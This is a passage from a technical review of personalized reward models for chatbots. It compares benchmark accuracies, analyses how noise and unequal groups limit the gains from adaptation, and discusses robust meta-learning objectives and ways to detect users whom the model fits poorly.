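|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| GPO | 50.5% | 55.4% | 50.3% |
| VPL | 50.2% | 57.7% | 50.1% |
| Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL) | 52.7% | 58.8% | 50.2% |
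| Past choices in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| P-TTT | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

Meta Reward Modeling is almost 20 points more accurate than the shared model on UF-P-2 and 0.7 points more accurate on PRISM. P-TTT gains more than 25 points, but nobody seems to have tested it on real people's choices.

These results provide little evidence about accuracy on new users, because UF-P has no new users and Wang and colleagues report a single accuracy for PersonalLLM's training and unseen users combined. Each group supplies half of the test comparisons, so P-TTT could have reached 61.3% by doing equally well on both groups, or by scoring 70% on training users and under 53% on unseen ones.

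A shared model's accuracy on PersonalLLM also depends heavily on how researchers set up the simulation. It scored 48.8% in Wang and colleagues' version and 89.0% in Xu and colleagues'. The ten reward models that simulate users in Xu and colleagues' version evidently agree about most pairs. The score near 50% in Wang and colleagues' version suggests either that users split about evenly on the chosen pairs or that a small language model failed to learn their shared preferences. Adaptation could therefore raise accuracy by up to about 50 points in Wang and colleagues' version, but by only 11 in Xu and colleagues'.

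### Why the gains shrink with real people

Because UF-P-2's two users disagree about every pair, a perfect personalized model would be 50 percentage points more accurate than a shared one. UF-P-4's four users may split three to one on a pair, and a shared model can then be right for three of them, so the shared model does better on UF-P-4 and adaptation gains less.

Real people agree with each other more. Suppose, for illustration, that 85% of people share the majority's preference on a typical pair. A shared model that has learned the majority's taste would then correctly predict 85% of users' underlying preferences, so even perfect knowledge of each user would add only 15 percentage points.

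Inconsistent choices, which UF-P's simulated users never make, reduce the measurable gain further. Suppose that choices match underlying preferences 80% of the time, the rough guess from the previous section. A model that is right about the underlying preference in a share q of comparisons then predicts the actual choice in

0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

of them. Every point gained in q adds only 0.6 points to the accuracy that researchers measure, so the 15-point gain would look like nine.

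Noise can't account for most of the gap between PRISM and UF-P-2. Under the formula, the shared model's 64.2% accuracy corresponds to predicting about 73.7% of underlying preferences correctly, and Meta Reward Modeling's 64.9% corresponds to 74.8%. Without noise, the gain would still be only about 1.2 points. If choices matched preferences just 70% of the time, the noise-free gain would be about 1.8 points.

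So either PRISM participants' tastes overlap even more than in the invented example, or current methods miss most of the differences between them. The accuracy figures are consistent with both explanations, but they also suggest that shared models have room to improve. If 85% of people shared the majority's preference, a shared model that was right only 73.7% of the time could still gain about 11 points by learning common tastes better, without any input from new users.

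### Descriptions of users and strong general models

A large general-purpose language model can also act as a judge, predicting which response a user will prefer without training on the population. Ryan and colleagues designed SynthesizeMe to give such a judge information about the user. The language model predicts which response the user chose in each past comparison and explains its prediction. The method keeps only the explanations that led to correct predictions, and the model uses them to write a short description of the user, or persona. The method then selects the past choices that, together with the persona, best predict the user's other choices.

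For testing, Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench from PRISM and Chatbot Arena. They kept users with at least five comparisons (723 from PRISM and 131 from Chatbot Arena), prompts that another model rated as suitable for personalization, and pairs on which five language-model judges strongly disagreed. This filtering should favour personalization because it removes many pairs on which almost everyone agrees. The results below are for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

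| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| Judge with persona and past choices | 61.6% | 55.2% |
| GPO | 56.7% | 56.5% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| Shared reward model | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| The same model trained with personas | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| The same model trained with personas and past choices | 69.7% | 62.7% |

Information about the user clearly helps the judge, but the shared reward model is much more accurate than the judge or any of the earlier personalized reward models.

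The size of its lead is misleading, though. The shared model trained on about 43,500 examples from PRISM and 23,000 from Chatbot Arena, which is all of the unfiltered data except the test comparisons. The filtered benchmark has only 23 training users from Chatbot Arena, too few to learn much about how people differ.

Adding personas to the same fine-tuned model is a cleaner test. This changed accuracy by between −1.2 and +0.7 points across three model sizes and both data sets, well within the margin of error. The personas may contain little information about the individual. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot, and a language model checked whether each persona matched its user's statement. For personas written by the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it found a match 56.1% of the time, compared with 46% to 47% for a random participant's statement.

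On PRISM, a more capable judge still scored well below the much smaller Llama model trained on other participants' choices. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model in 2025, scored 56.5% without a persona and 57.8% with one. On Chatbot Arena it scored 68.1% without a persona and 66.4% with one, but Ryan and colleagues suspect that its developers had trained it on the public Chatbot Arena data. General ability apparently doesn't substitute for data on what a particular group of people tends to choose. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) found that general-purpose reward models did better than ordinary language models on general questions but worse on questions specific to a user.

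*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 2,830 questions, each from a different user. Each question came with a list of points that the user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered those points and another that avoided them. Human annotators gave the two answers fairly similar scores for accuracy and relevance. For covering what the user wanted, on a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the first answer about 4.9 and the second about 1.5.

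Without any information about the user, Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate model tested, at 72% to 76% depending on the subject area. With the list of points, its accuracy rose to between 98% and 99%. The difficulty is therefore finding out what the user wants, since the model can judge the answers almost perfectly when it has this information.

The personalized reward models did worse than the general ones. Built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, GPO scored 59% to 68% and VPL 58% to 67%, while a shared model built on a smaller Llama model scored 69% to 71%. But the benchmark has only one question per user, so the personalized models had no past comparisons to adapt to. Ma and colleagues instead trained them on Chatbot Arena and modified them to work from a profile of the user's earlier questions, or from no profile. The results show that the modified methods work poorly on this task,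 but they don't measure how well the models adapt to a user from a few choices.

Models with no information about the user also do surprisingly well on a benchmark meant to isolate personal preference. Ma and colleagues explain that many of the points users want are things most people would want. The rejected answers were also somewhat less helpful, scoring 4.3 to 4.6 compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones. A simple classifier that counted only words such as "the" and "of" picked the right answer 61% to 65% of the time. This shows, as they argue, that style alone can't solve the benchmark, but it is well above guessing. Part of the general models' 76% may therefore come from detecting differences in writing style between the chosen and rejected answers.

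### Accuracy and the quality of responses

Accurate predictions benefit users only if the reward model leads a chatbot to give them better responses, either by choosing among several drafts or by supplying the reward in training.

When a reward model selects one of two drafts, its accuracy equals the probability that the user gets the draft they would have chosen. An increase from 64.2% to 64.9% would therefore give users the draft they prefer for seven more prompts in 1,000, provided that the drafts differ as much as the pairs in the test data. Two drafts from the same chatbot are usually more alike, which makes them harder to rank.

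With three or more drafts, it matters which comparisons the reward model gets wrong. Suppose a user likes draft A best, then B, then C. One reward model ranks them A, C, B, and another ranks them B, A, C. Each gets two of the three comparisons right, but only the first puts the user's favourite at the top. Training a chatbot on a reward model also pushes it towards responses that the reward model overrates, and test pairs rarely include such responses. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between reward models' accuracy and the performance of the chatbots trained on them, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce chatbots that performed quite differently.

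Ma and colleagues examined this link on personalized questions, using six general-purpose reward models and a small chatbot. They used each reward model to select the best of 16 drafts and, in a separate test, to supply the reward for reinforcement learning. A language model given the user's list of points then scored the results from 0 to 1. The chatbot averaged 0.136 before any selection or training.

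| Reward model | Average accuracy | Score, best of 16 | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7 billion parameters | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork V2, 8 billion | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork V2, 1 billion | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork V2, 3 billion | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2, 1.8 billion | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

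The chatbot trained with the least accurate reward model gave the second-best responses in both tests. Two reward models with accuracies of around 66% made the chatbot worse than it was before training. The training had no penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, which makes it easier for the chatbot to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

Ma and colleagues' data don't support their conclusion that accuracy on their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a chatbot. The rank correlation between accuracy and response quality was 0.26 for choosing among drafts and 0.37 for training, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With only six models, a correlation would have to be about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Both correlations are higher than those for PersonalRewardBench, but a single model can change the result substantially. Leaving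 out the smallest InternLM2 model would raise the correlation for choosing among drafts from 0.26 to 0.70. None of the six reward models adapts to users, so the experiment also can't show whether better personalized accuracy leads to better personalized responses.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only predictions, not generated responses, so the effect of their 0.7-point gain on users is unknown. *P-GenRM* (2026) trains a chatbot with a personalized reward model, but three language models, not users, rate the responses.

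Adapting the reward model may also add little if the chatbot already has information about the user. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) had a chatbot write 64 drafts with the user's profile in its prompt, then measured how closely the selected draft matched the wording of a reference text for that user. VPL, given comparisons built from up to eight of the user's past interactions, did no better than a ranking model that needed no labelled comparisons from the user. The paper's explanation is that the profile had already personalized all the drafts, so the remaining task was mostly to pick a good one.

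Neither the FSPO nor the PReF study with volunteers compared personalized responses with those of a chatbot guided by a shared reward model trained on the same data, so neither shows whether a personalized reward model works better than a shared one.

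## Users unlike those seen in training

A personalized reward model can raise average accuracy and still serve some people badly. Cai and colleagues found nearly equal accuracy for seen and unseen users, which suggests that being new is not in itself the difficulty. But researchers usually divide users into these groups at random, so both groups have much the same tastes. Researchers can learn little from such a split about users whose preferences are rare in the training population or absent from it. They could run a harder test with PersonalLLM by taking its most varied setting, leaving out of training all the simulated users who follow one of the ten reward models, and then testing on them.

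Papers often treat four problems as one: a user's tastes may be rare in the training data, or absent from it, or the user may choose inconsistently or change their mind over time. Cai and colleagues, for instance, describe hard-to-learn users as people with "unique or inconsistent feedback". All four problems can produce the same low accuracy, but they need different remedies.

### A newcomer who dislikes both qualities

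In the invented example, 80% of training users are type A, with weights (1, 0) for thoroughness and warmth, and 20% are type B, with weights (−1, 1). Suppose a newcomer has weights (−1, −1) and likes short, cool answers, a taste nobody in training had. The newcomer judges the same three pairs as before and picks the answer their weights favour in each.

| Choice | Thoroughness, chosen minus rejected | Warmth, chosen minus rejected | Chance for this user | Chance for type A | Chance for type B |
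|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 62% | 27% | 82% |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 62% | 62% | 18% |
| 3 | −0.5 | −1 | 82% | 38% | 38% |

An encoder trained on this population can, in effect, only compare how well the two types fit the user's choices, and neither fits well. Type A would make all three choices 6.3% of the time and type B 5.6% of the time, so the choices barely change the starting odds, and the encoder gives type A a probability of 82%.

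One gradient step from (1, 0) leads to weights of about (0.15, −0.63), which predict two of the three choices correctly, up from one. But the weight on thoroughness is still positive, because the step began at a point that suits the majority. The same step from (0, 0) would have led to (−0.5, −0.75), which predicts all three correctly, so starting from what the model learned from other users makes its predictions worse for this person.

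This pull towards the majority comes from minimizing the average loss. It improves predictions for most newcomers and is strongest when a newcomer has supplied few choices. The prior that Koo and colleagues build from other users' latent codes has a similar effect. When a user has little data, the model relies on the population, which helps only if the population includes people with similar tastes. In the extreme case, posterior collapse, the model ignores minority preferences altogether, as Kim and Kim point out.

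Some models can't represent the newcomer at all. Bose and colleagues require each user's weights on the base reward functions to be non-negative and to add up to one. If the base functions were the rewards of types A and B, every permitted combination would give warmth a weight of zero or more and so get the third choice wrong. Cai and colleagues don't constrain the weights this way, so they allow weights of −2 and −1 on the same two functions, which give exactly (−1, −1). However, a short step from a starting point that suits the majority may not come close to those weights.

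### What more data can repair

An encoder can recognize a rare taste if the newcomer makes more choices. If type B users made up 20% of the population, a type B newcomer would need to make about four choices like those in the example before the encoder typically gave even odds that they were type B. If type B users made up 2%, it would take about 11. Including more type B users in training would also help, since a real encoder may never learn to recognize the type from only a handful of them.

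More choices can make the encoder's estimate worse when the user's taste was absent from training. Suppose the (−1, −1) user keeps judging the three pairs in equal numbers, choosing at random with the probabilities in the table. After 30 choices, the encoder would typically put the odds on type A at more than 80 to 1. Type A describes this user poorly, but better than type B does, so evidence for it accumulates.

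Gradient steps can make better use of additional data here. Even without more data, two further steps on the original three choices reach about (−0.94, −1.30), which predicts all three correctly. This works because the two base functions, thoroughness and warmth, are enough to describe the newcomer's taste. If a necessary base function were missing, further steps couldn't make up for it.

When a user chooses inconsistently, more comparisons help the model estimate the user's underlying preference, but they can't make the next choice any more predictable. Some choices only seem inconsistent because the model lacks context, such as whether the user is choosing for a friend, and more comparisons without that context might not help.

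When a user's taste changes, their earlier choices become misleading evidence. Suppose a user makes 30 choices as type A and then becomes type B. An encoder that weighs all choices equally would typically need about 37 new ones before it gave the two types equal probability. An encoder that received only the latest ten choices would typically give type B a probability of about 90% after ten new ones. However, this cut-off leaves less evidence about users whose taste hasn't changed.

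One limitation Cai and colleagues list is that their method assumes users' preferences don't change. They note that existing benchmarks mostly provide snapshots of preferences, so testing a method on changing preferences would require new data as well as a way to update the model.

### The Robust Personalization Objective

Cai and colleagues try to protect poorly served users during meta-training. Ordinary meta-training adds up the users' query losses, so a taste that 2% of users share contributes about 2% of the sum. Their Robust Personalization Objective gives more weight to users whose losses remain high after adaptation. With Lᵢ for user i's query loss, it minimizes

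Σᵢ σ( (Lᵢ − τ) / γ ) · Lᵢ.

The threshold τ separates the hard users in a batch from the others. It is the (1 − ρ) quantile of the users' losses, so a share ρ of the users have losses above it. A user whose loss equals τ gets a weight of 0.5, and the smoothing parameter γ determines how sharply the weight increases with loss around that point. In the main experiments, ρ and γ are both 0.5.

Those experiments use batches of only two users, so "hard" means harder than one other person. If the two losses are 0.9 and 0.5 and τ is halfway between them, the weights are 0.60 and 0.40, which is a mild correction. The weighting also depends on who is in the batch, since an ordinary user counts as hard when paired with an easy one.

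Larger batches make it possible to identify hard users more reliably. Accuracy for the worst-served tenth of users rose as the batch grew from two to eight, then fell, while overall accuracy declined throughout. With batches of eight, Cai and colleagues also tried a stricter threshold, reducing ρ from 0.5 to 0.1 to concentrate on the hardest cases. This lowered accuracy both overall and for the worst-served users.

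A very small γ also worked badly. As γ approaches zero, the formula becomes a switch that keeps users above the threshold and drops the rest, yet Cai and colleagues got better results when they used such a switch directly. They suggest that a small γ changes the size of the gradients. If the gradient passes through the weight as well as the loss, part of it grows in proportion to 1/γ for users near the threshold, which could make training unstable.

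### How much of the worst tenth is bad luck

The objective raised accuracy for the worst tenth of unseen PRISM users from 37.2% to 37.9%. Accuracy over all unseen users rose by 0.4 points, so only about 0.3 points of the worst tenth's 0.7-point gain were specific to that group. An accuracy of 37.9% also looks worrying, because guessing would give 50%.

But the worst tenth consists of the users who scored lowest on the test, and with few test pairs, some users will score low by chance. The table shows what would happen if the model's true accuracy were 65% for every user and each user had 10 or 15 independent test pairs.

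| Unseen users | Without the objective | With the objective | Chance alone, 10 pairs | Chance alone, 15 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 37.2% | 37.9% | 37.4% | 42.8% |
| Worst 20% | 43.5% | 43.9% | 43.7% | 47.6% |
| Worst 50% | 52.7% | 53.2% | 52.8% | 55.3% |
| All | 64.5% | 64.9% | 65.0% | 65.0% |

With ten pairs, chance alone would reproduce the measured figures to within half a point, so the results would be no evidence that the model serves some users worse than others.

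The number of test pairs per user is therefore crucial, but Cai and colleagues don't report it. They follow Bose and colleagues' division of PRISM, which used half of each unseen user's conversations for adaptation, an average of 3.87 comparisons, and the other half for testing. With four test pairs per user, chance alone would put the worst tenth at about 21%. Real differences between users would push that figure lower, so Cai and colleagues must have extracted more pairs from the same conversations.

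The SynthesizeMe study got about 43,500 training examples from PRISM, or roughly 30 per participant, so half of a user's data would be about 15 pairs. If those pairs were independent, the measured results would imply that true accuracy varies across users with a standard deviation of around nine percentage points. However, several of the pairs would come from answers to the same prompt, so they would carry less evidence than independent ones, and chance would explain more of the spread in measured accuracy.

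Reddit TL;DR doesn't have this problem, because each annotator has almost 1,900 test pairs. If the true accuracy were 69% for everyone, the worst tenth would score about 67% by chance. Cai and colleagues report that their method had the highest accuracy for the worst-served users on this data set too, and that result is much harder to attribute to luck in the test pairs. But the worst tenth of the 20 unseen annotators is only two people. The annotators had also all learned to apply the same standard, so this data set is a poor place to look for unusual tastes, even though its measurements are the most precise.

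Researchers could learn more from PRISM by using half of each user's test pairs to identify the worst-scoring tenth of users and the other half to score them. Users who were in the worst tenth only by chance would then score about 65% on the second half. Tracking the same users across methods would also help. Cai and colleagues' code splits the users and their comparisons again for every training run, and each method's worst tenth is defined by its own errors, so a higher figure for one method doesn't necessarily mean that it does better for anyone in another method's worst tenth.

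### High loss from noise

A high query loss can mean that the model has learned the wrong preferences for a user, or that the user's choices are hard for any model to predict. The Robust Personalization Objective treats both cases the same way.

Suppose one user's choices match their preferences 60% of the time and another's match 90% of the time. If the model gives both users' preferred responses a probability of 60%, its average loss is 0.67 for the inconsistent user and 0.55 for the consistent one. The objective puts more weight on the inconsistent user, whose loss is already as low as it can be, than on the consistent one, whose loss would fall to 0.33 if the model gave the correct probability of 90%.

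A stricter threshold may have failed to help because the hardest tenth of a batch probably includes many people whose choices are noisy or whose few query comparisons happened to be odd.

A better target would be the avoidable part of the loss, the difference between a user's current loss and the lowest loss any model could achieve for them. Reddit TL;DR has enough labels per annotator to estimate this by fitting a separate model to each person. If the personal model also has a high loss on new pairs, the annotator is probably inconsistent or responding to something the model's features don't capture. PRISM participants supplied too few comparisons for such an estimate.

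### Training for the worst case

The Robust Personalization Objective is a soft version of an older idea. In *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2020), the aim is to minimize the largest loss instead of the average:

min over θ of max over i of Fᵢ(θ),

where Fᵢ is the average query loss on task i after the inner step. The algorithm keeps a weight for each task, starting with equal weights. Each round increases the weights of tasks with high losses relative to the others, and updates the starting point with the weighted gradients.

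Collins and colleagues tested it on the sine waves that Finn and colleagues had used, but they trained on 95 tasks with small waves and only five with large ones, then tested on waves of every height. They also used Omniglot, where each alphabet was a task and the model had to tell the alphabet's characters apart. The table gives results on the full range of waves and on new alphabets.

| Test | Average, MAML | Average, task-robust | Worst task, MAML | Worst task, task-robust |
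|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves, 5 points (squared error) | 1.02 | 1.09 | 3.89 | 2.82 |
| Sine waves, 10 points (squared error) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 2.57 | 1.68 |
| 5 characters, 1 example each (accuracy) | 93.5% | 93.1% | 82.5% | 85.3% |
| 20 characters, 1 example each (accuracy) | 67.6% | 74.3% | 49.7% | 58.4% |

Performance on the worst task improved every time, though average performance usually fell slightly. On 20-character problems, average performance on new alphabets also rose. MAML's training on these problems favored large alphabets because it sampled each alphabet in proportion to the number of possible 20-character problems, whereas the task-robust version sampled every alphabet equally often. Some of the gain may therefore come from equal sampling rather than the emphasis on high losses.

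Collins and colleagues also prove that if a new task is a mixture of the training tasks, its expected loss is at most the worst training loss plus terms that shrink as each task gets more data. A mixture here means that each set of examples comes from one of the training tasks, picked at random with fixed probabilities.

The (−1, −1) user falls outside this guarantee. On the third pair, types A and B both choose the warmer, more thorough response 62% of the time, so any mixture of them does too, but the (−1, −1) user would choose it 18% of the time. Waves of intermediate height aren't mixtures of small and large ones either. The experiment therefore shows that the method can work in cases the theorem doesn't cover, though it isn't guaranteed to.

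Minimizing the worst-case loss is risky when each task is a user, because a single training user who picks responses at random could in principle make a useless reward model optimal. No model can get that user's expected loss below 0.69, and a model that predicts 50% for everybody has exactly that loss on every user, so no model can do better by this criterion. Collins and colleagues suggest defining tasks broadly, so that each covers many similar problems. For preferences, that would mean treating a group of users as one task, so that one person's noise matters less.

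### Giving each group equal influence

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, study what happens when the groups are unequal. Like Koo and colleagues, they use federated learning. A server averages the models that a few users' devices have trained locally and sends the result out for further training. Afterwards, each device fine-tunes the shared model on its own data.

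Their 40 simulated users belong to four groups, which differ in whether they want elementary or PhD-level answers and humorous or serious ones. With ten users in each group, the shared model predicted 50.4% of choices correctly before fine-tuning and 93.5% after ten local fine-tuning steps. Their explanation is that everyone's data teach the model to detect the level and humour of an answer, while the opposing preferences cancel out, leaving the model close to neutral so that a few steps can shift it towards either preference.

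They then changed the group sizes to 15, 15, 5 and 5, so that most users wanted elementary answers. The shared model's accuracy was 61.8% both before and after ten steps of local training. Its starting accuracy was near 98% for one of the large groups and near 10% for one of the small ones. On the pairs it got wrong, it scored the rejected response 27 reward units higher on average, compared with about 2 when the groups were equal in size. Local training nearly always moved these predictions in the right direction, but ten steps corrected only 2% of them.

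Balanced sampling fixed this. Each training round used one user from each of the four groups and a fifth user drawn at random, and accuracy after ten local steps rose to 92.4%. When the groups are unknown, the method uses the first half of training to find them by training several models and repeatedly assigning each user to the model that best predicts their choices. It then trains a new shared model with balanced sampling. Dividing the users into two or three groups instead of four worked about as well, with accuracies of 91.0% and 92.8%.

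The failure with unequal groups was partly due to stopping training early. With 400 rounds of training instead of 200, ordinary sampling reached 90.6% after ten local steps, and the two methods were level after 80 steps. Kim and colleagues conclude that imbalance slows adaptation but doesn't prevent it. The delay could still matter for a new chatbot user, because 80 training steps on a handful of choices would cause overfitting.

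The experiment doesn't directly test users unlike those seen in training. Every simulated user took part in training, and the model had more than a thousand comparisons from which to adapt to each one.

With 34 real annotators from Reddit TL;DR, accuracy after 240 local steps was 64.4% with balanced sampling and 63.0% without it. This was a single run with 50 test pairs per annotator, so the gap is about 24 choices out of 1,700. Accuracy also varied less between annotators with balanced sampling. Its standard deviation was 6.8 points, about what chance alone would produce, compared with 9.1 without it. With two larger language models, accuracy was 1.8 and 0.9 points higher with balanced sampling but varied slightly more between annotators.

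Balancing can only increase the influence of tastes that are already in the data. In the invented example, it would change the starting odds from four to one to even. The original newcomer, whose choices suggested type B, would then get an 87% probability of being that type instead of 62%. The (−1, −1) user would get 53% for type A and 47% for type B, although neither describes them. Balancing also makes predictions worse for a type A user, who is in the majority, than the true odds would before that user has made any choices.

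### Noticing a poor fit

Even if a system can't prevent a poor fit, it may be able to detect one. The simplest check is to test how well the adapted model predicts choices from the same user that it hasn't yet adapted to. This check needs many choices to be reliable. Suppose the model is right 65% of the time for ordinary users but only 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, for atypical ones. If the system flags anyone for whom the model gets four or fewer of ten choices right, it will catch 38% of the atypical users and wrongly flag 9% of the ordinary ones. If it instead flags anyone for whom the model gets 22 or fewer of 40 right, it will catch 79% and wrongly flag 12%.

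The probability that the model assigned to the user's choices is more informative than a count of errors, but it has the same weakness when there are few choices. In the invented population, the (−1, −1) user's three choices are the least likely of the eight possible patterns, yet one in 16 ordinary users would make them.

Asking more questions helps if some of them can expose a user who is neither type A nor type B. Pairs on which the two types have identical preferences, like the third pair, can do this, but a system that selects questions by information gain would never ask about them. For example, both known types would choose a response that is one unit more thorough and two units warmer than its rival 73% of the time, while the (−1, −1) user would choose it 5% of the time. If the system asked four such questions and flagged anyone who rejected that kind of response every time, it would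 catch 82% of users with this taste and wrongly flag about one ordinary user in 200. It may therefore be worth asking a few questions whose answers seem predictable, although they can reveal only the kinds of disagreement they test for.

Repeating a question can help distinguish unusual users from inconsistent ones. If a person's choices match their preferences 90% of the time and the errors are independent, they will give the same answer both times in 82% of cases. If their choices match only 60% of the time, this falls to 52%. People may remember their first answer, so the system would have to repeat the question much later or use a very similar pair. To detect a change in taste, the system can compare its accuracy on recent and older choices.

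The other response to a poor fit is to fall back on the shared reward model. Kim and Kim's adaptive conditioning aims to do something similar for users with uninformative latent codes. But an encoder can be confident and wrong about a user, as it is about the (−1, −1) user. A safer rule would compare the adapted and shared models on choices that neither has used, and personalize only as far as the adapted model predicts those choices better.

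Falling back to the shared starting weights suits inconsistent users best, because it stops the model from fitting their noise. A user whose taste was absent from training would get what the majority likes. In the example, the shared starting weights correctly predict one of the (−1, −1) user's three choices, and the imperfectly adapted weights predict two. When the model fits such a user poorly, it is better to keep adapting and ask for more choices, provided that the base reward functions can express what the user wants.
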